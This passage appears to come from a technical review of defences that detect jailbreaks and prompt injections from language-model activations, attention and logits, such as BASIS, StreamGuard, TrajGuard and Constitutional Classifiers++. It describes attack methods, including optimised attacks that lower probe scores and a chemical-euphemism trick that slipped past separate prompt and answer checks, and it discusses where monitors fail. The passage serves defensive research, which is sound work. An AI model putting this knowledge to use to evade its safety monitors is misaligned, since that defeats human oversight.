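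A gate could look for a strong harmfulness signal with a weak refusal signal, the combination to expect when a jailbreak is about to work. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard is simpler. It uses only the harmfulness signal, so it also flags harmful requests that the model would have refused anyway. Using Qwen2's activations, it detected 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

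The combined signal would miss some attacks. *HARC* (2026) finds that jailbreaks can suppress either signal before the model produces any output, and different classes of attack do so in different ways. If a jailbreak suppresses the harmfulness signal, the gate has no mismatch to detect. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) divides refusal into components for different categories of request, so a single refusal score may work better for some categories than others.

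*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) found that harmful content and unsafe tool use correspond to almost unrelated directions in a model's activations, so a probe trained on dangerous requests may miss an unauthorised payment described in harmless words.

### Attacks the probe has not seen

These signals would be less useful if they worked only for familiar attacks. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this for probes that predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. They made 10,800 attempts using 35 attack methods and trained the probes on the last prompt token of five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On new examples of familiar methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

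Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. Accuracy on the omitted method usually averaged below 70% and was often worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model with little safety training, where the probes transferred well. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, so no single signal identifies all of them.

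The models are now old, but later studies have mostly tested whether detectors of attack *presence* transfer. The closest newer evidence is Dong and colleagues' probe for attack success, which reached an AUROC of at least 0.825 on unseen data. That result is more encouraging, but their six attack templates, three of which share most of their wording, are much more alike than Kirch and colleagues' 35 methods.

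Kawasaki and Lee found that Attention Tracker transfers badly to agents. Its average AUROC across five models was 0.97 on short, single-turn injections but 0.57 on AgentDojo, where injections sit inside long tool results. In one model they examined closely, 41.7% of the heads attended relatively more to the user's instruction when an injection was present. Attention Tracker excludes these heads because it selects only those whose attention to the instruction falls. A classifier that learned a separate weight for every head reached 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on AgentDojo, but only 0.62 when trained on Attention Tracker's synthetic sentences. Probes on last-layer activations did no better, averaging 0.58 on datasets they had not been trained on.

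The exact figures are uncertain because the AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases. They also conflict with Dong and colleagues' results, in which a probe trained on AgentDojo reached 0.965 on two other agent benchmarks. The amount of training data probably explains some of the difference. Dong and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of turns and found that probes with small training sets tended to learn quirks of those sets.

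Kawasaki and Lee measured whether an attack was present, so their results don't directly contradict Attention Tracker's 0.949 on successful attacks. But Gupta and Tembey obtained that figure with single prompts in a tidy template. Before relying on Attention Tracker's score to let attacks through to an agent, an operator would need to test it on attacked runs of that agent, labelled by whether the attack succeeded.

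## How does a defence that predicts prompt injection success work?

In August 2026, Qin and colleagues published BASIS, a defence that tries to block only the injections the target model would follow. One probe estimates whether an injection is present and another estimates whether the model will follow it. Both read the model's attention while it processes the prompt, so BASIS can block an injection before the model writes anything.

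### The attention competition ratio

For each attention head, BASIS calculates an attention competition ratio, ρ. It is the same ratio that the public code of Hung and colleagues calculates as a head's focus:

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data)

S_ins is the head's total attention to the instruction, and S_data is its total attention to the text the instruction applies to. Suppose an injection in a film review lowers a head's attention to the instruction from 0.54 to 0.24 and raises its attention to the review from 0.06 to 0.36. The ratio S_ins / (S_ins + S_data) then falls from 0.90 to 0.40.

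Attention Tracker averages the ratio over a few selected heads, but BASIS trains two probes on the ratios of all the heads, and each probe has its own weight for every head.

The exact formula matters little. Qin and colleagues tried five alternatives, including one that used only the attention on the data, on reading comprehension with Qwen3-8B. The breach probe's AUROC stayed between 0.947 and 0.953.

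### Two probes and one rule

Both probes are logistic, like the linear probe described earlier, but they take attention ratios as inputs instead of activations. Training penalises large weights, which sets the weights of most heads to exactly zero. The presence probe for Qwen3-8B keeps only about 10 heads per task. Most of these have negative weights, so the presence score rises when their ratios fall. The breach probe typically keeps 100 to 300 heads, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative weights.

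BASIS refuses an input only if both scores exceed their thresholds:

Refuse if p_presence > τ_p and p_breach > τ_b

The following example uses invented weights and just three heads, A, B and C:

p_presence = σ(6 − 10ρ_A)

p_breach = σ(2 − 8ρ_B + 4ρ_C)

| Input | ρ_A | ρ_B | ρ_C | p_presence | p_breach | Decision at 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Clean review | 0.90 | – | – | 0.05 | not needed | Pass |
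| Resisted attack | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.08 | Pass |
| Breach | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.88 | Refuse |

Head A responds about equally to both attacks, so only head B can be used to distinguish them, because its attention stays on the instruction when the model resists. Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B. In one head with a large influence on the breach probe, the ratio stayed high for resisted attacks and spread over much lower values for breaches.

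The rule differs slightly from multiplying the two probabilities and comparing the product with one threshold. If both scores were 0.6, BASIS would refuse the input, but a threshold of 0.5 on their product would allow it, because the product is only 0.36. The two rules rarely disagree when the presence score is close to 0 or 1, as it usually was in these tests.

### Making the breach labels

Qin and colleagues inserted the injections themselves, so they knew which inputs contained one. The breach labels came from the undefended runs described earlier, in which a fixed rule checked each answer for the injected string.

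The breach probe was trained only on attacks, because clean inputs would have trained it partly to detect attacks, which the presence probe already does. This training happens before deployment. In live use, BASIS uses only the attention from the pass the model already makes over the prompt, so it needs no extra generation.

On sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B, the breach probe reached an AUROC of about 0.97 with only 100 training examples. Increasing the number to 3,000 raised the AUROC to between 0.98 and 0.99 and cut FPR-S from roughly 11% to 5%, while breach recall stayed between about 93% and 96%.

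### Results on sentiment classification

The study covered six open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four tasks: sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. For each task, Qin and colleagues prepared 2,000 clean inputs and 2,000 attacks and kept a quarter for testing. The attacks ranged from a plain request for the string to fake system notices and false claims that the original task was finished.

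They also wrote six prompt templates for each task, each adding to the previous one. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification, with 500 test attacks per template. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Template | What it adds | Resisted attacks | FPR-S | Residual attack success | Breach recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | Task and text in one user message | 322 | 12.4% | 1.6% | 96% |
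| 1 | Task moved to the system message | 235 | 8.9% | 3.8% | 93% |
| 2 | Tags around the text | 457 | 9.2% | 1.8% | 79% |
| 3 | "Output:" after the text | 450 | 6.2% | 1.2% | 88% |
| 4 | Task repeated after the text | 500 | 0.2% | 0.0% | – |
| 5 | Warning to ignore instructions in the text | 500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

BASIS lets most resisted attacks through and still stops most breaches. Templates 4 and 5 are a weak test of the gate because none of their attacks would have worked without it. Residual attack success overstates how well the gate works for template 2, where it missed 9 of 43 breaches, compared with 8 of 178 for template 0.

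The next table compares BASIS with other detectors on the same task and model. The ranges cover all six templates, and the last column gives the average false-positive rate on clean reviews.

| Defence | FPR-S | Residual attack success | Clean inputs refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta's original Prompt Guard | 100% | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 86.4–92.4% | 0.0–1.2% | 1.2% |
| A separate language model as detector | 90.7–95.3% | 0.0–6.8% | 0.8% |
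| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Attention Tracker | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BASIS, presence probe only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BASIS, both probes | 0.0–12.4% | 0.0–3.8% | 0.0% |

Known-answer detection and Prompt Guard are poor baselines because, at the thresholds used, the first refused everything and the second refused nearly everything, including clean reviews. Attention Tracker and the presence probe make a fairer comparison because they caught every attack without refusing any clean reviews. BASIS is somewhat less secure than these two but preserves more legitimate work. With templates 0 and 1, the separate language model let more breaches through than BASIS and also refused more of the resisted attacks, over 90% of them.

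The attacks in this study were easy to detect. Attention Tracker reached an AUROC of 1.000 for every model, compared with 0.794 for Qwen in Gupta and Tembey's test, which used more varied attacks. In a live system, the presence probe would probably miss some attacks, and BASIS lets through any input the presence probe misses, whatever the breach probe's score.

### Other tasks and a larger model

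Averaged over the six models, BASIS did best on sentiment classification and worst on translation.

| Task | AUROC, breach against resisted | FPR-S | Breach recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment classification | 0.982 | 9.3% | 94.9% |
| Summarisation | 0.968 | 15.5% | 94.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 0.944 | 18.2% | 91.4% |
| Translation | 0.919 | 30.7% | 92.3% |

Translation was hardest with Qwen3-32B, the largest model. Even with the strongest template, 190 of 500 attacks succeeded when the model had no defence. BASIS let 50 of those 190 through and refused 38.4% of the attacks that the model resisted. The separate language model let 11 through but refused 93.9% of the resisted attacks. An operator who cared mainly about security would have good reason to choose the simpler detector in this case.

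With the same model and template, only one of the 500 attacks on sentiment classification succeeded, and BASIS caught it. Results from one task therefore don't reliably predict results on another. Qin and colleagues train a separate probe for each pair of model and task.

### Does the breach probe predict breaches?

BASIS needs separate scores for detecting an attack and predicting its success, because how easily an attack is detected only partly predicts whether it will succeed. When Qin and colleagues used the presence score to tell breaches from resisted attacks, it reached an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe. Using the presence score for both decisions would mean refusing many more attacks that the model resists.

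To test whether BASIS needs two probes, they also trained a single probe on clean inputs and attacks together, with breaches as the positive cases and everything else as negative.

| Measure, averaged over models and tasks | Two probes | Single probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC on attacks | 0.953 | 0.949 |
| FPR-S | 18.4% | 18.7% |
| Breach recall | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| Clean inputs refused | 0.0% | 0.0% |

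The two probes together had a higher AUROC than the single probe in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and task, but the difference was usually tiny. Most of BASIS's advantage over an ordinary detector therefore comes from the breach labels. An operator could start with the single probe, but the second probe's score lets them log attacks that BASIS allows through, and they can adjust the two thresholds separately. Two probes can also form a boundary that no single linear probe can, because BASIS refuses an input only if it is on the wrong side of both lines.

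The breach probe's high AUROC could also come from recognising the template and ignoring the attack, because the probe learns from all six templates together and some are much safer than others. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar effect when predicting which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. A classifier given only basic facts about the prompt, such as the type of constraint, reached a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the two outcomes) of 0.80, while a probe on the model's activations reached 0.97.

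The counts in the sentiment table allow the same check for BASIS. A predictor that ranked attacks only by how often their template fails would reach an AUROC of about 0.85 across all 3,000 test attacks on Qwen3-8B, so chance is too low a baseline for judging the breach probe. The probe reached 0.986, so it does learn more than the template. Within template 0, for example, BASIS refused 96% of the breaches and 12% of the resisted attacks, a difference that recognising the template couldn't have produced.

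The attention heads that the probes select suggest that an injection's presence and its success are separate inside the model too. For summarisation with Mistral-Nemo, the presence probe used 7 heads, mostly in shallow layers, while the breach probe used 149, mainly in middle and deep layers.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar order in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* by changing the model's activations. In runs where a model was about to follow an attack, they replaced its activations at one layer with the average from runs where it had resisted. In a 36-layer model, the replacement had little effect up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it made the model resist in about 90% of cases. A probe could already detect the attack from the first layer.

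This supports the idea behind BASIS, but mostly for direct attacks with standard wording. On two public datasets with more varied wording, the replacement worked at most about 12% of the time. When Wen and colleagues placed the instructions inside retrieved documents, the replacement worked in 43.3% of cases, but random noise of the same size worked just as often.

Their experiments also raise a problem for breach labels based on a single run. When they sampled several answers to the same prompt, the model sometimes resisted and sometimes complied, but a label from one run records only one of those outcomes. An operator whose model samples its answers could run each attack several times and label it with the share of runs in which the attack succeeds.

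The biggest gap in these tests is that Qin and colleagues did not report how well the breach probe works on unfamiliar types of attack. Its score of 0.953 comes from attack types included in its training data. They did run this test on the presence probe, training it on one type of attack and testing it on the others, and its AUROC stayed at 1.000. But Kawasaki and Lee and others have shown that presence detectors can fail on new kinds of data, and Kirch and colleagues found that predictions of jailbreak success were often worse than chance on attack methods left out of training.

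### Scoring a prompt template before deployment

BASIS also uses the breach probe to compare prompt templates. The Instruction Robustness Score (IRS) for a template P and model M is:

IRS(P, M) = 1 − average p_breach over the test attacks

If three attacks had breach scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the average would be 0.4 and the IRS would be 0.6. If the breach probabilities are right on average, the IRS equals the share of attacks that the model resists.

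The table gives the score for three sizes of Qwen3, averaged over the four tasks.

| Template | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.420 | 0.355 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.287 | 0.184 |
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.452 | 0.390 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.510 | 0.455 |
| 4 | 0.473 | 0.770 | 0.748 |
| 5 | 0.516 | 0.814 | 0.837 |

With a weak template, the largest Qwen3 model is the easiest to hijack, probably because it is good at following instructions, including injected ones. The same skill helps it follow the developer's warning when the template is strong. Moving the task to the system message often lowered the score, though developers might expect it to help. Repeating the task after the text improved the score most consistently.

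Across all 144 combinations of model, task and template, the IRS had a rank correlation of −0.99 with raw attack success, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. This is less impressive than it looks because the breach probe had already learned from attacks on all six templates. It could have ranked them almost perfectly by learning only the average breach rate of each one.

The score would save the most work on a new template, since an operator could estimate its robustness without generating any answers. For a template already in the training data, the operator has run the attacks to make the breach labels and can count how many succeeded. Qin and colleagues did not test the score on a template left out of training.

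Comparing templates is useful even without the score. On sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B, repeating the task after the text reduced successful attacks from 50 to zero. Improving the prompt doesn't block any inputs, so it makes sense to do that before tuning a gate.

### Attacks optimised against BASIS

An attack gets past BASIS if either of its two scores is low enough, so an attacker who knows how BASIS works can target either one. Qin and colleagues tested both approaches with attackers who had full access to the model and probes. The attackers optimised their text to hijack the model and lower one of the scores at the same time. All the tests used Qwen3-8B, sentiment classification and template 3.

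The most successful method targeted the breach probe, with these results:

| Measure | Ordinary attacks | Optimised attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of attacks | 500 | 50 |
| Raw attack success | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Breach recall | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Residual attack success | 0.6% | 24.0% |

Residual success rose so much because raw success rose and breach recall fell at the same time. If breach recall had stayed at 94.0%, only about 5% of attacks would have succeeded despite the defence, even with raw success at 90%. The lower recall would have allowed only about 3% through if raw success had stayed at 10%.

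BASIS stopped 33 of the 45 breaches in the optimised attacks. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for breach recall runs from about 59% to 84%. BASIS stopped every breach from the other optimised attacks, including those aimed at the presence probe, but each of those tests also had only 50 samples. Other attackers might do better with more attempts or a different method.

Qin and colleagues report these results only for both probes together, so it isn't clear how many of the 12 missed breaches the presence probe alone would have stopped. An operator would need that number to know how much of the risk comes from letting detected attacks through.

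### Access to the model

BASIS needs attention data that hosted models don't normally provide. Even an operator who runs an open model may have to change the software, because FlashAttention, a widely used fast method for computing attention, processes attention scores in blocks and discards each block after use. This limitation is described in *OrigaMI* (2026), a paper about a system for running models with inspection tools.

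Qin and colleagues point out that their probes add only two short calculations, but this leaves out the resources needed to get the attention scores. Kawasaki and Lee found that storing all the attention scores for a 2,048-token prompt raised peak memory use from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes. A probe on activations needed 2.2 gigabytes. They expect that software would need less memory if it saved only the last token's scores, which are the ones they use.

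*OrigaMI* replaces FlashAttention with a version that exports only the scores above a chosen cut-off. This saves memory but could distort BASIS's ratio. In a long document, a head may spread its attention over hundreds of words that each fall below the cut-off. The software would then drop most of S_data, and the ratio would be too high. An operator using this version should train the probes on scores filtered with the same cut-off.

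### Single-turn tasks

Every test in the study has one instruction, one piece of text and one answer. An agent, however, reads many tool results over many steps, and an injection in one result may affect an action several steps later. BASIS makes one prediction from one prompt, and its breach labels describe only the next answer.

The useful heads may also be different in agents. Kawasaki and Lee trained classifiers on the same kind of ratio and compared the weights from each dataset on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. Weights from AgentDojo scored between 0.06 and 0.17 against those from the other datasets, while weights from different samples of AgentDojo scored 0.80 on average against each other. The comparison used a small AgentDojo sample and only one model, but it suggests that an operator would have to retrain BASIS on runs of the agent instead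 of reusing probes from simple tasks.

### Injections with fixed goals

Every injection in the study is an instruction to output a fixed string and nothing else. This makes the labels reliable and easy to produce, but real attackers often want an answer that looks normal. For example, an attacker might want an assistant to write a workshop announcement that is correct except for the starting time, changed from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m.

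Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, compared such attacks with ones that had fixed, unrelated goals. They gave each attack set three attempts and counted it as successful if any attempt worked. Against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist injections, attacks with fixed goals succeeded 3.2% of the time, compared with 36.7% for attacks that aimed for a plausible but incorrect answer and 18.4% for those that aimed for a harmful addition or action. All seven models in the study were more vulnerable to both of these types than to attacks with fixed goals.

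When attackers choose subtler goals, the model may resist a smaller share of attacks, so BASIS may save less work. The breach probe may also miss these attacks, because the model still does most of the original task and its attention may stay largely on the instruction. Nobody has tested BASIS on them. Training it for them would require a way to judge whether the injection made each answer wrong, which is much harder than looking for a string.

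### Breaches and harm

BASIS treats every breach as equally bad and every resisted attack as safe to allow, but a resisted attack can still spoil the user's task. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that ignore an injected instruction also drop text that the task needs. In one example, the user asks for a list of every university in a document, and the injection asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that doesn't answer "California" has resisted the injection, but its list is incomplete if it also leaves out Stanford.

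The Llama 3.3 70B model followed 52.2% of these injections and dropped the text in 3.5% of cases. After training to resist injections, it followed 0.7% but dropped the text in 29.0%. The trained model is far more resistant by BASIS's definition, but many of the answers that a gate would let through are incomplete. This matters especially for translation, where a correct answer should include a translation of the injected sentence. FPR-S counts the refusal of any resisted attack as unnecessary, so it can overstate how much useful work the gate preserves.

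Breaches vary in how much harm they do, from a film quote in place of a sentiment label to a false bank account number that costs someone a lot of money. BASIS would give these two the same score if it predicted that both attacks were equally likely to succeed. An operator who wanted to predict harm instead of breaches would have to label the offline runs by the damage each answer could do and train the probe on those labels.

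## How can harm be predicted while a model is writing its answer?

Some jailbreaks hide what they ask for. A request written in a cipher may look meaningless to a filter that reads only the prompt, but the model has to work out what it means before answering. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared activations in several open models. At the end of the prompt, the activations for jailbreaks were often much like those for ordinary requests, but they moved towards those for openly harmful requests as the model wrote its answer. This happened almost at once in Vicuna-7B and took more than 37 tokens on average in Llama-2-7B.

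A partial answer leaves less to predict than the prompt alone, because after 50 tokens the model has already made many of the choices that affect the outcome.

Waiting for more of the answer before predicting harm uses computation, and the user may already have read part of a harmful answer by then. The operator can hold back the first words, but this delays the whole answer. In the tests in *AERIC* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters took about 1.2 seconds to write up to 64 tokens. On that hardware, waiting for 64 tokens would delay the first visible word by about 1.2 seconds, and waiting for five would delay it by about a tenth of a second.

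### The first five tokens

Before choosing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, used these scores to measure whether a model was leaning towards complying or refusing. They listed phrases typical of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and phrases typical of refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I cannot". The margin at token *t* is:

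S_t = average of the ten highest compliance logits − average of the ten highest refusal logits

If the two averages are 14 and 11, the margin is +3 and the model is leaning towards complying.

Park and colleagues tested three jailbreak methods on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 60 harmful requests for each pair of model and method. The table shows how well each score separated successful attempts from failed ones. The last column averages the AUROCs of the 12 pairs.

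| Score | AUROC, all 720 attempts | AUROC, average within pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Margin before the first token | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Average margin, first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Average margin, whole answer | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| Refusal keywords | 0.748 | 0.702 |

Waiting for five tokens adds only 0.012 within pairs. The gain looks much larger over all attempts, but much of it comes from differences between models and attack methods. Results ranged from 0.52 for a multi-turn attack on Qwen2.5 to 0.96 on Llama 3.1 for GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request. Only five of the GCG attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded. A classifier that combined 13 features of the margin reached 0.826 over all attempts, but some of those features describe the whole answer, so this isn't an early prediction.

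Park and colleagues also tried a stop rule, which replaces the answer with a refusal if the margin has not fallen below zero within five tokens. It cut attack success from 39.6% to 13.1%, although it stopped none of the successful multi-turn attacks. It stopped no answers to plain harmless questions, but it did stop 46.0% of answers to harmless requests wrapped in the same way as the attacks.

The margin must therefore have fallen below zero early in the answers to plain questions, even though the model had no reason to refuse them. This suggests that the margin depends partly on the prompt's format, and that the rule partly detects the format the attack uses. A stricter version, which also requires a low margin before the first token, reduced false stops to 12.6%, but 22.5% of attacks then succeeded.

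The rule needs the logits of all the listed phrases, which most hosted models don't provide. When Park and colleagues simulated an interface that returns only the 20 highest-scoring tokens, at most about 3% of the tokens on either list appeared.

An earlier detector needs less access. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on the 50 highest logits at each of the first five tokens and adapted it to GPT-4 with fewer scores. But every attack in their data had succeeded, and they compared these attacks only with harmless prompts. Their results therefore show that early logits can reveal an attack, but not whether they can distinguish a successful attack from a failed one.

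### Detecting unsafe text and forecasting it

Many gates that work during generation are boundary detectors, which look for the first point where the text becomes unsafe. A forecaster instead estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, give the example of an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A boundary detector may pass these words because they contain no instructions yet, but a forecaster should give them a high score because the likely continuations are harmful.

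Their forecaster, StreamGuard, learns to estimate this value:

V(*x*, *y*) = average harmfulness of the complete answers that could follow prompt *x* and partial answer *y*

To make the training targets, Kavumba and colleagues had four language models each write four continuations of a partial answer. A safety classifier scored the 16 completed answers from 0 to 1, and their average score became the target. If 12 answers scored 1 and four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. A neutral opening such as "The" gets a low target even when it comes from a harmful answer, because most of its continuations are harmless. For a finished answer, the target is its own label.

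In use, StreamGuard reads the prompt and the text so far and gives a new risk score after each token, without generating continuations. Two unsafe scores in a row trigger the gate. The next table compares it with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a boundary detector of the same size. The first three rows cover 813 unsafe answers, and the last covers harmless answers whose wording resembles that of harmful ones.

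| Result | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged by the end of the first unsafe sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Flagged later | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Never flagged | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Harmless answers flagged | 4.5% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard misses fewer unsafe answers without flagging more harmless ones. But the test counts an alarm as on time even if it comes at the end of the unsafe sentence, when the user may have read nearly all of it. The test doesn't show how many tokens of warning the forecast gives. The two systems also have different base models and training data, so forecasting may not explain the whole difference.

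How readily the forecaster flags an answer depends on how the continuations' scores are combined. When Kavumba and colleagues used the highest of the 16 scores as the target instead of the average, StreamGuard flagged 95.1% of unsafe answers on time but also flagged 6.8% of harmless ones.

StreamGuard reads only text, so an operator can use it with a hosted model. Each decision took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds in the systems tested, less than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took to write a token. But its forecasts reflect what the four models that wrote its training continuations would write next, and the target model may behave differently. When trained on continuations from Llama 3 8B alone, StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of unsafe answers on time, compared with 85.9% when trained on continuations from Qwen2.5 7B alone. If the target model often starts to comply and then refuses, StreamGuard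 may overestimate the risk. An operator could address this by having the target model write the training continuations.

### Following the model's activations

TrajGuard and AERIC both read the target model's own activations as it writes, so they need an open-weight model or the provider's cooperation. TrajGuard first uses 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions to locate a harmless region and a harmful region in the activations of eight layers. It then takes these steps:

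1. At each token, it measures how far the activations are from the centre of each region. The risk score is the distance from the harmless centre minus the distance from the harmful one.
2. It averages the score over the eight layers and recent tokens, so that one unusual word doesn't trigger an alarm.
3. If the score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, it pauses the answer. A language model, by default the target model itself, then reads the prompt and partial answer and judges whether they are harmful.
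4. If the judge finds harm, TrajGuard stops the answer. Otherwise it resets the score and lets the model continue.

AERIC has no second judge. It uses three small linear probes with 387 trained parameters in total. The first predicts whether harmful text will begin within a fixed number of tokens. The second looks for signs of a safe or supportive answer, because a conversation about self-harm, for example, can be intense without being harmful. The third measures whether the activations have moved away from the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe answers. AERIC combines their scores:

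risk = hazard − α × support + β × drift

The constants α and β set the weight of the last two probes. AERIC then smooths the risk over time and raises an alarm when the smoothed risk crosses a threshold.

| Measure | TrajGuard | AERIC |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 12 jailbreak methods, four models | Two sets of plain harmful requests, two models |
| Detection | Average attack success fell from 52–75% to 2–10% | Alarm within 64 tokens on 47–74% of requests |
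| Timing | Average alarm after 18 to 86 tokens, depending on the attack | Alarm within 8 tokens on 34–68% of requests |
| False alarms | 1.5 percentage points more on XSTest | Threshold set to allow at most 10% on safe calibration data |
| Added time | 5.2 ms per token | 2.3% |

AERIC seems to give earlier warnings, but its alarms don't necessarily prevent harm. The test counts an alarm on any harmful request, even if the model was about to refuse. With Qwen3-8B on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, about nine in ten alarms came within the first eight tokens, so the monitor may be responding mainly to the request. On average it withheld between 24 and 42 of the 64 tokens the model could write, but some of these could have been part of a refusal.

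*AERIC* gives better evidence that the monitor recognises harm that isn't explicit. On DiaSafety, where a reply may be harmful only in context, its AUROC with Qwen3-8B was 0.714, compared with 0.683 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. On a set of harmful advice, the AUROCs were 0.858 and 0.822. Both comparisons use the score at the end of the answer, so they don't measure how early AERIC can predict harm. AERIC has a clearer advantage in speed, because it adds little time, while Qwen3Guard-Stream increased the time to generate an answer by 79%.

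TrajGuard's results come closer to measuring harm prevented, because GPT-4o judged whether each attack had produced a harmful answer. But the activations alone were not precise enough, and false alarms on harmless requests rose by 18.4 percentage points without the system's judge. The system is therefore partly a boundary detector that uses the activations to determine when to check an answer and the judge to decide whether to stop it.

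TrajGuard was also only modestly better than a good prompt filter. Qwen3Guard, which checked only the prompts in this comparison, reduced average attack success to between 7% and 9%, and did slightly better than TrajGuard on Mistral-7B. TrajGuard helped most with disguised requests. On Vicuna-7B, it cut the success rate of DeepInception, which hides a request in layers of fiction, to 16%, versus 33% for the prompt filter. TrajGuard also took longest to detect this attack, raising an alarm after about 86 tokens on average, when a user could already have read several sentences. Liu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker with full access to the model and defence could keep the activations away from the harmful region.

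### Changing the continuation instead of refusing

A gate that predicts harm early doesn't have to end the answer. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, propose a filter that rejects individual tokens when they make a safe answer too unlikely. A small neural network reads the target model's activations and estimates V, the probability that the finished answer will be safe. (In StreamGuard a high value means danger, but here it means safety.) At each step, the filter works as follows:

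1. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities.
2. The filter estimates V for the answer so far plus each candidate.
3. It accepts the first candidate with a value of at least *c*, the threshold.
4. If every candidate falls below *c*, it takes the one with the highest value.

As long as the first candidate passes, the model writes what it would have written without the filter. If a candidate fails, the model can continue differently, such as by giving general safety information instead of instructions. Because of the last step, the filter never stops an answer, so it can still let a harmful one through when all the candidates are bad.

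Einbinder and colleagues proved a limit on unnecessary interventions. If *p* is the chance that the model answers a given prompt safely without the filter, then:

P(V falls below *c* at some point | the answer would have been safe) ≤ *c*/(1 − *c*) × average of (1 − *p*)/*p*

The average is over prompts whose unfiltered answers are safe. If *p* is 0.9 for every prompt and *c* is 0.3, the limit is 0.3/0.7 × 0.1/0.9, or about 5%. Raising *c* to 0.5 increases the limit to about 11%.

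The proof assumes that the filter uses the true value of V, but in practice it uses an estimate. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set *c* using safe answers kept out of training, so that the filter changes no more than a chosen share of safe answers. In their tests, the actual share stayed close to that limit.

The table shows the share of answers judged harmless on three datasets. Controlled decoding, the alternative method, adjusts each candidate's probability according to its predicted safety.

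| Dataset | No intervention | Controlled decoding | Value filter | Chosen limit on safe answers changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

The filter made answers safer, but at settings that allowed it to change roughly half or more of the answers that were already safe. This would be unacceptable if each change were a refusal, but a change may affect only a few words. Across a range of settings, the filter's answers stayed closer to the originals than the other methods' answers did. Its balance of safety and helpfulness was similar to theirs or somewhat better.

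The table shows controlled decoding at the mildest setting tested, so a stronger setting might narrow the gap. The same 8-billion-parameter Llama model also supplied the safety labels for training and judged the results, so the filter may have learned some of the judge's mistakes. All three datasets are older than the filter and therefore contain no attacks designed to evade it. An attacker who could raise the estimate of V would get a harmful answer with no intervention.

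### Judging the answer together with the prompt

An attacker can also hide harm in the answer. In one attack on an earlier Anthropic defence, the prompt told the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. The defence checked prompts and answers separately, and the answer looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two checks with an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt and then reads the prompt and answer together as the model writes.

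This classifier took a lot of compute to run, so the final system has two stages. A linear probe reads the activations of the target model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, throughout the answer. When its score is high enough, a separate classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to stop. The probe sent about 5.5% of ordinary traffic to the second stage. Because a high probe score only triggers another check, the probe can be sensitive without causing many refusals.

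Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In the cost column, the older defence is 100.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost |
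|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

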